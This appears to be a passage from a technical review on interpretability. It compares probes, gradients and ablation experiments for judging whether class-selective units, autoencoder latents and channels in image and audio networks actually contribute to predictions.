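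$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero at every observed point, so both functions produce the same data and the same value of every statistic. But the effect of the intervention is now $\alpha(\Delta) + \bar{u}^\top\zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average change. If $\bar{u}$ is not in $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this effect any real number.

This applies to correlations, differences between class means and probe coefficients. It also applies to class frequency, because replacing $F$ with $F_\zeta$ changes neither the activations nor the true labels.

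The proof assumes that adding a linear term to a possible output function always gives another possible one. It also assumes that the functions are smooth and that the averages of the squared changes and gradients are finite. The probe's target must be the model's output, possibly rescaled and with random noise, and the intervention must leave the rest of the network unchanged.

How much the result matters in practice depends on $V$. With $n$ inputs, $V$ has at most $n - 1$ dimensions, so 100 pictures span at most 99 of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's final layer. With a million varied pictures, $V$ might include every direction, and this argument would no longer apply. A regression on all the features together could then recover the weights of a linear final layer. In earlier layers, even a $V$ that includes every direction may not be enough, because different curved functions can agree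 at all the observed points but have different slopes there.

### Why a probe's prediction differs from the effect

The second result of Guo and colleagues splits the error of a linear probe into three parts. Take a probe that predicts the output $Y$ from one feature $h_j$. If the intervention changes this feature by $\bar{u}_j$ on average, the probe predicts that the output will change by

$$\rho = \bar{u}_j\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(h_j, Y)}{\mathrm{var}(h_j)}$$

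In the data, other features vary along with $h_j$. When $h_j$ differs by $\bar{u}_j$, the best linear guess at how much all the features differ is

$$v = \bar{u}_j\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(H, h_j)}{\mathrm{var}(h_j)}$$

This is an activation pattern of the kind that Haufe and colleagues describe, applied to the probe. With $\gamma$ for the average gradient, the gap is

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v^\top\gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar{u})^\top\gamma}_{\text{omitted-variable term}} - \underbrace{E\big[(\Delta(H) - \bar{u})^\top(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}}$$

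The paper gives one example for each term, in which the other two terms are zero.

| Activations | Output | Change | Probe's prediction $\rho$ | First-order effect $\alpha$ | Nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $h^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual, −2 |
| $(X, X)$ | $h_2$ | Add 1 to $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | Omitted-variable term, 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $h^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit-gradient covariance, −0.5 |

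The **Stein residual** can arise when the output is a curved function of the activations. For example, if the output is $h^3$ and the observed activations are $-1$ and $1$, the straight line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both. The residual is zero if the output is linear in the activations, or if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction. Activations after a ReLU can't follow such a distribution.

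**Omitted-variable term.** The probe's slope includes the effect of other features that vary with $h_j$ in the data, which the intervention does not change. With the two identical features, the slope reflects a rise in both, but the researcher raises only the first.

The omitted-variable term also explains the suppressor case. A probe on $x_2$ has a slope of 0 because $x_2$ is unrelated to the output, yet raising $x_2$ alone by 1 lowers $x_1 - x_2$ by 1. The pattern is $v = (1, 1)$, the change is $\bar{u} = (0, 1)$ and the gradient is $\gamma = (1, -1)$. The omitted-variable term is therefore 1, which is the full difference between the probe's slope of 0 and the actual effect of −1. This term can make a probe overstate the effect of an unused feature or miss the effect of a used one.

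**Edit-gradient covariance.** An ablation removes whatever activation a feature has, so it changes the feature more in some inputs than in others. If the output is also more sensitive to the feature in those inputs, multiplying the average change by the average gradient gives the wrong answer. In the third example, the average change is −1 and the average gradient is 0.5, so their product is −0.5. But the entire change occurs in the inputs where the activation is 2 and the gradient is 1, so the average of the products is −1. The covariance is zero when the change is the same for every input.

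The split requires only that the probe feature varies and that the squared activations, changes and gradients have finite averages. Guo and colleagues also assume that the gradient changes continuously, which holds for the language models they tested but not for networks with ReLUs. But the algebra uses only the gradients at the observed activations, so it should still work for a ReLU network if no observed activation falls exactly on a kink.

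### What access to gradients changes

The non-identification result applies to someone who sees only activations and outputs. A researcher who has the network knows $F$ and doesn't have to infer it from data. One backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients during training, gives the slope of the output with respect to every feature, including in directions in which the data never vary. The three functions that fit the same two points have gradients (0, 1), (1, 0) and (10, −9), which distinguish them. In tests on language models, gradients also predicted the effects of interventions much better than probes did.

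A gradient still describes only small changes. In the third example, setting the feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 for half the inputs and leaves it at 0 for the other half, so the average drop is 0.5. The probe happens to predict this exactly. The first-order effect is twice as large because the curve is steeper at 2 than it is on average between 0 and 2.

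## Are class-selective units important? Ablation and retraining experiments

The examples of two identical features, and of a signal and its suppressor, show that association and contribution can differ in principle, but not how often they differ in trained networks. Researchers have tested this mostly with class selectivity, which compares a unit's mean activation for its preferred class with its mean activation for the other classes. If selectivity were a good guide to contribution, removing the most selective units should do the most damage. Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether it does, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure damage.

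### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time and recorded how much the loss on test pictures rose. The loss, which training minimises, is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

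In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting a removed unit to its mean did more damage than setting it to zero, so Morcos and colleagues used zero throughout. They point out that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably harm the network. After a ReLU, the mean can easily be such a value. Suppose a unit has an activation of 20 in a tenth of the pictures and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 2, which it never takes. Fixing it at 2 changes the next layer's input for every picture, while fixing it at 0 changes that input for only a tenth of them. However, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a few cases in which the mean did slightly less damage.

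Morcos and colleagues then measured the Spearman correlation between units' selectivity and the damage from removing them. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). On MNIST it was 0.095, so selectivity was almost unrelated to damage. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps was no more harmful than removing unselective ones. The results were similar with mutual information, a measure that is also high for units with information about several classes.

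Morcos and colleagues also had indirect evidence from batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Networks trained with it had less selective feature maps and were more robust to the removal of many of them. They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that it may be misleading to explain networks through such units or the inputs that activate them most.

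### Damage to individual classes

Later in 2018, Zhou and colleagues ran similar ablations but measured the loss of accuracy in each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the ImageNet version, a unit for trade signs on a white background mattered for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

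For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. The measured drops are probably somewhat too large, because the search also picks units whose removal looks harmful only by chance on the images used for the search, but chance can hardly explain a drop of 40 points. A class's accuracy can therefore depend heavily on a few units in a layer of 256.

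### How both findings can hold

When all classes have the same number of test pictures, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. A 0.2-point fall in overall accuracy across 365 classes is therefore a total loss of 73 points in class accuracy. Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these points, and the other 363 classes lose an average of about 0.1 points.

Averaging accuracy over all classes understates the effect of removing a selective unit. A perfectly selective unit is active for only one class, so setting it to zero can't change the prediction for a picture of any other class. Even if the network then misclassified every picture of that class, overall accuracy on Places would fall by less than 0.3 percentage points. Removing a less selective unit can affect more classes and so can reduce overall accuracy by more. Zhou and colleagues found that removing more selective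 units reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

This explanation fits ImageNet and Places better than it fits the original result on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, if ablating a unit lowered accuracy on one class by 23 points and didn't affect the others, overall accuracy would fall by 2.3 points, which would be easy to detect. Averaging over classes therefore can't fully explain the correlation of −0.428.

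In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) removed units one at a time from the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19 and measured the loss on ImageNet pictures. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43 in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, but only −0.09 in the next. The first layer also had 597 units of above-average selectivity whose removal slightly improved the network overall. Removing one of these units typically raised the loss for the category it preferred and lowered the loss for the other 999.

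A selective unit can therefore support its own class and still slightly harm the network's overall performance. But the effects of single units were tiny, and Kanda and colleagues tested only the five pictures per category that the networks recognised best. The networks probably classify such pictures by wide margins, so the experiment may miss units that matter mainly for difficult pictures.

Another experiment kept 1,000 units of a layer and varied the mix of selective and less selective units. Layers with both kinds performed better than layers with only one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that selective units are useless.

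### Can selectivity predict the worst-hit class?

Zhou and colleagues called the relationship between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class particularly strong. In their review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) put the correlation at about −0.22 and called it relatively weak. Barrett and Morcos also worked on the original study. The correlation is negative because a drop in accuracy counts as a negative change, so more selective units did more damage. The CIFAR-10 result measures damage as a rise in loss, so a negative correlation there means that more selective units did less damage.

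With a correlation of this size, one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Barrett and colleagues point out that some highly selective units were critical to a class but many others were not. An analyst who knew only that a unit was selective would know little about how much any class depends on it.

The largest class loss is also a noisy measure. Removing almost any unit will move some pictures across a decision boundary, in both directions. Among hundreds of classes, a few will lose several correct classifications by chance, and taking the maximum selects those classes.

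To estimate roughly how large the problem is, suppose that removing a unit causes the classifier to get a random 2.5% of all pictures newly wrong and another random 2.5% newly right, so that no class really depends on the unit. Places has 200 validation pictures per class and ImageNet has 50.

| | Places | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 365 | 1,000 |
| Validation pictures per class | 200 | 50 |
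| Typical chance change in one class's accuracy (standard deviation) | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Expected largest loss in any class | about 5 points | about 10 points |

A 10-point loss in the worst-hit class could therefore be meaningless on ImageNet. Losses of 23 or 50 points on Places are far too large for this explanation, and the affected classes also make sense, since hostels and bedrooms contain beds.

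The noise blurs the ranking of units by damage, which could make the true relationship look weaker than it is. Less selective units also tend to affect more pictures, so they may move more of them across a boundary and produce a larger maximum loss by chance. A better test would find each unit's worst-hit class on one half of the pictures and measure the loss on the other half.

Zhou and colleagues ran one useful control, in which they rotated a layer's activations so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of units, then removed one coordinate at a time. Taking a maximum over classes inflates the results for random mixtures too, but removing real units caused larger losses. So individual units specialise more than arbitrary directions.

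They also tested whether a unit's selectivity for every class could predict which class would suffer most from its ablation. A simple classifier trained on the units of three networks predicted the right class for 38% of the units in two others. This is much better than guessing among 365 classes, and noise in the "right" answers may have lowered the score. A unit's preferred class is a reasonable first guess at which class it matters to most, but an auditor would need to check it because the classifier was wrong about most units.

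### Comparing units from different layers

Amjad and colleagues suspected that part of the original result came from analyzing units from different layers together. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Two units in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four units, more selective units seem to matter less. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

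Selectivity generally rises with depth while the damage from removing a unit falls, so ranking units across all layers can give a different result from ranking them within a layer. Amjad and colleagues tested both rankings on small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They removed growing numbers of units in order of selectivity, measured by how much a unit's behavior on one class differs from its behavior on the whole dataset. When they ranked the units of all layers together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked units within a layer, removing the most selective ones usually did more damage than removing random ones.

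Some of this within-layer relationship between selectivity and importance may simply reflect inactive units. In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of 250 units were ever active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing the other 180 made almost no difference. A unit that is never active has no selectivity and no effect, so a layer with many such units will show a positive correlation even if selectivity is unrelated to importance among the active ones.

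Simpson's paradox also can't fully explain the results in the convolutional networks, because Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each layer and still found it negative in early layers. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it. How well selectivity predicts importance seems to depend on the layer and the training method, so a single correlation for a whole network has limited use.

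### Retraining with a penalty on selectivity

All of these experiments damage a network after training. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that this can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. The later layers learned their weights with the removed unit present, so accuracy may drop only because those layers had no chance to adjust to its absence. Ablation can also understate a selective unit's importance, because other units may compensate for its loss.

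Their solution was to control selectivity during training. The selectivity index is differentiable, meaning that training can calculate how each weight affects it, so they added it to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual one for classification, the cross-entropy. Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The second term contains the network's mean selectivity:

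$$\mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_u$$

This averages the selectivity $SI_u$ over the $U_l$ units in each layer, then over the $L$ layers, so that wide layers don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, which has to be selective to predict a class.

The sign of $\alpha$ determines whether the loss favors high or low selectivity, and its size determines how strongly. If $\alpha$ is −1 and the mean selectivity is 0.35, the second term adds 0.35 to the loss. Lowering the mean selectivity to 0.22 reduces that term by 0.13. When $\alpha$ is positive, higher selectivity lowers the term. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each setting.

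| Network | Normal mean selectivity | Training against selectivity | Training for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.35 | At 0.22, accuracy rises from 51.6% to 53.6%; at 0.12, it is the same as normal | Accuracy falls at the weakest setting tested, and to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$ |
| ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 2.5 times lower: no loss; about 20 times lower: about 2 points lost | About 5 points lost at $\alpha = 0.7$ |
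| A network similar to VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 5 times lower: 0.5 points lost; 10 times lower: about 1 point lost | Accuracy falls at the weakest setting tested |

The networks did not need most of their class selectivity, and one of them improved when it was reduced. Raising selectivity above its normal level always hurt accuracy. Extra dead units did not explain this, because accuracy still collapsed when Leavitt and Morcos changed the activation function so that units could no longer die.

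A network could reduce the penalty by spreading each class-selective signal over several units, so that no single unit looks selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest selectivity. In the networks trained against selectivity, even these combinations were less selective than normal, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum hardly changed. The penalty therefore did not just redistribute selectivity among units, but combinations of units close to the output still carried class-selective signals.

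Layer position also mattered in another experiment. Lowering selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little difference to ResNet20. Lowering it in only the last three improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. Selectivity seems to be more useful near the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

In the original dispute, the retraining results are good evidence that image networks don't need highly selective units to reach normal accuracy. They are much weaker evidence about whether an existing network uses the selective units it has. Retraining produces a network with different weights, and if that network can recognise bedrooms without a bed unit, it doesn't follow that another network makes no use of its own bed unit. An auditor who wants to explain a prediction therefore has to examine the network that made it.

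### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn selective units if they can manage without them. They measured selectivity in ResNet-50 after each of 90 epochs (passes through the training data) on ImageNet.

Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. In the first three of ResNet-50's four groups of layers, it then fell over the next few epochs and leveled off, but it stayed high in the last group.

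Ranadive and colleagues then removed increasing numbers of units at different points in training, either in order of selectivity or at random. In the first three groups of layers, removing selective units did more damage in early epochs than in later ones, although the pattern was less clear in the second group. Random removal in these groups did about the same damage throughout training, and at every stage it did more damage than removing the most selective units. In the last group, by contrast, removing the most selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training.

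The next experiment used the penalty from Leavitt and Morcos, at a strength of $\alpha = -20$ and only in the first three groups. Applying the penalty from the start of training lowered the network's accuracy, which did not recover while the penalty remained. When the penalty began after one epoch or later, accuracy was close to normal. Leavitt and Morcos had found that much weaker penalties seriously reduced accuracy, but they applied them from the start of training and to more of the network.

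Ranadive and colleagues conclude that class-selective units are critical in the first epoch of training, and that those in a trained network are mostly left over from that epoch. They suggest that the network behaves almost like a linear model early in training, so later layers can use class-selective signals from earlier ones as a crude shortcut. As evidence, they report that the activations of early and late layers were much more alike in the first epochs than afterwards.

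"Critical" seems too strong to me given their other results. A network that had the penalty for only the first four epochs caught up with the normal one by about epoch 20, so missing the early rise in selectivity did no permanent harm. The penalty is also very large. At a mean selectivity of 0.4 it adds 8 to the loss, while a network that assigns equal probability to 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9. Any term of that size might disturb the first epoch, and increasing selectivity in the early epochs also lowered accuracy. Testing an unrelated penalty of the same strength would help to show whether the harm comes from reduced selectivity or from the size of the penalty.

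### Ablations from 2026

Recent experiments mostly follow Zhou and colleagues in measuring how much ablation lowers accuracy for each class. For example, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), which presents a method for naming what neurons respond to, reports that removing a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cat eyes mainly lowers accuracy for cats and their relatives.

Groups of units can have similarly specific effects. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) studies a network in which units with similar preferences lie close together, as in the brain's visual areas. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in its vision component impaired face recognition. Artificially activating face-selective units biased the network towards detecting faces.

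Kawamura and colleagues got mixed results with the audio network whose class-specific neurons they had counted. When they set 22 of its nearly 37,000 neurons to zero, all shared by the classes "anger" and "happiness", accuracy fell for both emotions and changed little for the others. They report that zeroing 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved accuracy for two other genres, country and pop, which they attribute to the network having relied too much on those neurons. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had no effect on the genres and small, scattered effects on the emotions. The class-specific neurons influenced the output in both cases, but zeroing them reduced accuracy for their own classes only in the emotion task.

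Melander and colleagues found that the most active features in the late layers of a vision transformer tended to work against the predicted class, even though activations in those layers contained more information about the class than activations in earlier layers.

Random neurons are also an imperfect baseline. Kawamura and colleagues chose neurons that are often active for the classes in question, so zeroing them probably changes the network's internal state more than zeroing the same number of random neurons does. Some of the extra damage may come from the size of the change rather than from what the neurons represent.

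*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing whole blocks of layers from an image network, one at a time, with making scrambled changes of the same size at the same place. Removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 points, but the scrambled changes did nearly as much damage, and removal was clearly worse for only one block. For three other blocks, removal had seemed worse by 0.12 to 0.14 points when compared with a single random scrambling, but with ten scramblings the differences shrank to between 0 and 0.09. Blocks are much larger than units, so these figures don't carry over directly, but the same control would show how much of the damage from removing a class-selective unit is specific to what it represents.

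## Removing features chosen by class frequency or by contribution

Removing a whole group of features is a stronger test than removing one unit, because fewer other features are left to compensate. If the features that are frequently active for a class support its predictions, removing them should lower accuracy on that class more than removing other equally active features would, and accuracy on other classes should mostly stay the same. If contribution identifies the important features better than frequency does, removing the same number of features chosen by contribution should lower accuracy on the class even more.

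### Frequent and random maps in CaffeNet

Kuwajima and colleagues checked their lists of frequent maps with two copies of CaffeNet. In one copy they zeroed the maps most often active for a class, and in the other they zeroed random maps from the same layer. They plotted accuracy on one sample class, which they don't name, against the number of deleted maps. Accuracy fell quickly when they deleted frequent maps, while the network was robust to the loss of random ones. They concluded that the frequent maps are important and that the layer probably contains redundant maps.

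At least some of the frequent maps must matter to this class, but random maps are a weak control. If normalising means dividing by a map's mean, a random map has an average normalised activation of 1 over the training pictures, while a frequent map has a normalised activation above 2 in many pictures of the class. Deleting a frequent map therefore removes more activity relative to the map's own average, whatever the map represents.

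The curve also covers only one class. Suppose that deleting ten maps lowers accuracy on ambulances from 80% to 30%. If average accuracy on the other 999 classes falls from 60% to 58%, the maps are fairly specific to ambulances. If it falls to 20%, the network depends on these maps for almost every class. The curve for ambulances would be the same in both cases, and the second is a real possibility because a map that is frequent for ambulances can be just as frequent for other classes.

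### Selectivity combined with activity

Experiments on single units left it unclear how well selectivity predicts damage. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) removed groups of units chosen by both selectivity and magnitude. A unit's selectivity for a class was the difference between its mean activation for that class and its mean activation for a random selection of other classes. Its magnitude was its average activation over all pictures. They divided each layer's units into four equal strips by selectivity, and each strip into four equal cells by magnitude. They then set one of the 16 cells, about 6% of the layer, to zero at a time.

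They tested AlexNet on 50 ImageNet classes and VGG16, ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 on eight. They measured damage by the rank deficit, the number of places the correct class drops in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. If the correct class falls from first place to fourth, the deficit is 3.

In all four networks, removing the cell whose units were both the most selective and the most active did the most damage. Removing that cell from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For the junco, a small bird, the drop never exceeded 60 places in any layer. Removing neighbouring cells usually did far less damage, even when their units were also selective. Ranking by selectivity alone averages these strong and weak effects, which may explain why earlier studies found weak correlations. The pattern was less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where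 other cells mattered too.

Hayne and colleagues also fitted a probe to each cell to test how well its units alone could identify the target class. Probes did well on units that strongly preferred the target class, and equally well on units that strongly preferred other classes. Yet removing the units that preferred other classes had little effect on the network's recognition of the target class.

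Setting units to zero would produce this difference even if the network used both kinds. Suppose unit A has a mean activation of 10 for bookcases and 2 for everything else, and unit B has means of 2 and 10. Each unit's means differ by 8, so a probe can use either one. But in a picture of a bookcase, zeroing lowers A by about 10 and B by only about 2. The network's bookcase prediction may still depend on B staying low, which can be tested by raising B, for instance to its overall mean.

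The most damaging cell consists of units like A, which have high activations for the class, so some of the damage may come simply from the size of the change. It's unclear how much, because the grid splits each strip by magnitude separately. The most active units in an unselective strip may therefore be far less active than those in the most selective one.

The rank deficits also cover only the target class, and a few pictures can dominate their average. For example, a picture whose correct class falls from 400th place to 700th adds 300 to the total, even though the network had already misclassified it.

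### Masking each class's latents in CLIP

CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures without a final layer trained for the task. It converts the picture and a short description of each class into lists of numbers, and chooses the class whose list is most similar to the picture's. Lim and colleagues inserted PatchSAE near the end of the image network. For each class, they ranked PatchSAE's 49,152 latents by patch counts in the training pictures. They then either kept only the top latents or removed only those, and varied how many they kept or removed.

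| Activations passed on | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, without the autoencoder | 68.25% |
| Rebuilt from all latents | 64.82% |
| Rebuilt with no latents | 0.1% |

Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. The removals should be compared with 64.82%, the accuracy with all latents kept, because the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction alone lowers accuracy by 3.4 points. A footnote mentions adding a "reconstruction score" to the rebuilt activations. If that score is the whole reconstruction error, these figures evidently don't include it, because adding it with all latents kept would have restored the original activations and accuracy.

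Removing a class's most active latents lowered accuracy severely. Removing the same number of random latents made no clear difference until the number was large, but this is a weak control. Only about 149 latents are active in an average patch, so 100 random latents include about 0.3 active ones. Lim and colleagues also used a better control, the latents most active across the whole dataset. Removing a moderate number of these had little effect either, so high activity alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. A class's own list may well include some of these general latents, in which case most of the drop came from removing the others on the list.

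### Does the mask give away the answer?

Lim and colleagues chose the latents separately for each true class but don't explain how they assigned a mask to each test picture. Presumably they used the mask of the picture's true class, in which case the mask contains information about the correct answer.

For example, a picture of an ambulance and a picture of a van might both have a stripe activation of 2 and a roof-rack activation of 3. The stripe adds its activation to the ambulance logit, and the roof rack adds its activation to the van logit. The ambulance mask covers only the stripe, and the van mask covers only the roof rack.

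| Latents used | Prediction for the ambulance picture | Prediction for the van picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Van (3 to 2) | Van (3 to 2) | 50% |
| Only those in the mask | Ambulance (2 to 0) | Van (3 to 0) | 100% |
| All except those in the mask | Van (3 to 0) | Ambulance (2 to 0) | 0% |

The two pictures have identical activations, so the classifier can't distinguish them. Choosing the masks by true class adds information from the labels, and the classifier then gets both pictures right when the masked latents are kept and both wrong when they are removed.

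Chatzoudis and colleagues' experiment with CLIP showed how much labels alone can raise accuracy. This is a serious problem for the experiments that keep only the top latents, because high accuracy doesn't show that those latents were enough for CLIP to find the answer.

The removal results are more useful. They come from 1,000 separate experiments, each of which removes one class's latents and tests only that class. A fall in accuracy is evidence that the latents support their own class. The results don't measure the overall accuracy of any single damaged network, or how removing the ambulance latents affects pictures of vans. To measure both the leak and the side effects, one would apply every class's mask to pictures of all classes. If keeping the ambulance latents makes CLIP label most vans as ambulances, the mask is determining the label.

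The leak is only partial, though. Lim and colleagues repeated the masking with MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a task by adding a few trained items to the inputs of its image and text networks. The adapted model could identify pictures of the king protea, a flower, using a small set of the class's top latents, but the original CLIP could not.

MaPLe also provides some of the best evidence that a latent's contribution can change without a matching change in its class frequency. On one half of the classes in a flower dataset, it raised accuracy from 56.3% to 88.1%, but the latents most active for each class hardly changed. On average, 10.8 latents per class were highly active both before and after adaptation, while only 0.01 rose into that group from a low level and 0.01 fell out of it. Lim and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from new connections between existing latents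 and classes. CLIP's text network produces the class weights, so adapting it can change a latent's contribution without changing its activation. On satellite images, however, about four latents per class became highly active after adaptation.

### Neurons for emotions and music genres

Kawamura and colleagues removed much smaller groups of class-specific neurons from their audio network, 22 in the emotion task and 26 in the music task. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random neurons. Unlike the CaffeNet test, both experiments recorded the effect on every class.

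In the emotion result, the loss was mainly for anger and happiness, as one would expect if the neurons supported the two classes they are associated with. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, likewise report causal evidence for emotion-sensitive neurons in three models that process both speech and text.

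The music result, a gain for country and pop, looks like the opposite. Accuracy for classical music and jazz was 100% before the removal, so it couldn't rise, and Kawamura and colleagues mention no loss for either. This doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons contribute nothing to the two genres that activate them.

But accuracy can hide a contribution when the margins are wide. Suppose the 26 neurons add 2 to the jazz logit in two clips:

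| Clip | Jazz and country logits before | After removal | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 10 and 4 | 8 and 4 | None, still correct |
| Country | 5 and 4 | 3 and 4 | Corrects an error |

The neurons support "jazz" equally in both clips, but accuracy changes only for country. This fits Kawamura and colleagues' explanation that the network had relied too much on these neurons. Measuring the margins would show whether that explanation is right. The dataset has only 100 clips per genre, including those used for training, so an accuracy gain of a few points may come from very few clips.

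### Single latents and blurred regions in aircraft pictures

Sharma chose eight latents by hand because they looked recognisable and differed from one another, then removed them one at a time by zeroing. Sharma tested each latent on the 50 image patches that activated it most and used a random latent as the control. The effects were measured against activations rebuilt with every latent in place, so they exclude the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

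| Change | Drop in the true-class logit | Drop with a random latent or region |
|---|---|---|
| Latent set to zero at its most active position | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Latent set to zero at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| Most active patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.080 |
| That patch and its neighbours blurred | 4.503 | 1.074 |

The classifier averages the 49 positions before its final layer, so a change at one position is divided by 49. This is partly why the figure of 0.007 is small. Removing a latent at every position had about 14 times the effect, which suggests that these latents were active over much of the picture.

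Blurring changes every latent that responds to the region, so its larger effect doesn't show how much the selected latent contributes. The clearest case is a latent for flap track fairings, the streamlined housings under an airliner's wings. Blurring its most active patch and the surrounding area changed 54% of predictions, more than for any other latent, but setting the latent to zero lowered the logit by only 0.012 and didn't change the margin.

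Sharma's figures can also be used to check, on a small scale, whether latents more strongly associated with one aircraft family have larger effects. Across the eight latents, the share of a latent's 50 strongest patches that come from the most common family correlates with the drop in the margin when that latent is set to zero everywhere, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.87. The latents most concentrated in one family therefore contributed more in this small sample, although all of the effects were small. The effect of blurring a latent's region did not predict the effect of removing the latent, with a correlation of about −0.4.

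No prediction changed when Sharma removed a latent, but this test was unlikely to change any. Even the larger blur left most predictions unchanged, so most of these pictures must have had wide margins.

### Channels chosen by contribution and by activation

Melander and colleagues made the most direct comparison. For each class, they took the contribution mode and the activation mode of ResNet-50 that correlated best with that class. They then removed the channels with the largest weights in each mode, or kept only those channels, and varied how many channels they removed or kept. For each target class, they also measured accuracy on another class chosen at random.

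For the spider class "black widow", they took channels from the two contribution modes that correlated best with the class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly lowered accuracy on black widows but left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify only black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, choosing channels by contribution was more reliable than choosing them by activation, and fewer channels had to be removed to stop the network from recognizing the target class.

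To compare layers, Melander and colleagues plotted accuracy against the percentage of channels removed, with one curve for the target class and one for the other class. They scored the effectiveness of removal by dividing the area between the two curves by the area under the other class's curve. For example, if the target class keeps an average of 20% of its original accuracy and the other class keeps 80%, the score is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.75. The score rose sharply between the sixth and seventh of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, so the choice of channels matters more in later layers.

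Channels from activation modes are a much stronger baseline than random channels, because the method selects them for their activity, while random channels are often nearly inactive. The advantage of contribution modes over activation modes is therefore unlikely to come just from larger changes to the activations. It may come partly from the sign of the contributions. Contribution modes cover only positive contributions, while an activation mode can combine channels that support the class with channels that oppose it, and the effects of removing both would partly cancel out. A useful additional control would be to choose channels by activation but exclude those with negative contributions.

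The results for other classes also leave open how the network does on close relatives of the black widow. Only five of the other 999 ImageNet classes are spiders, so a randomly chosen class is rarely one of them. Accuracy on black widows also doesn't show that the network with only the selected channels still recognises them, because a network that answered "black widow" for every picture would have perfect accuracy on that class and none on any other. Counting how many other pictures the network labels as black widows would show whether it recognises them or just gives that answer to everything.

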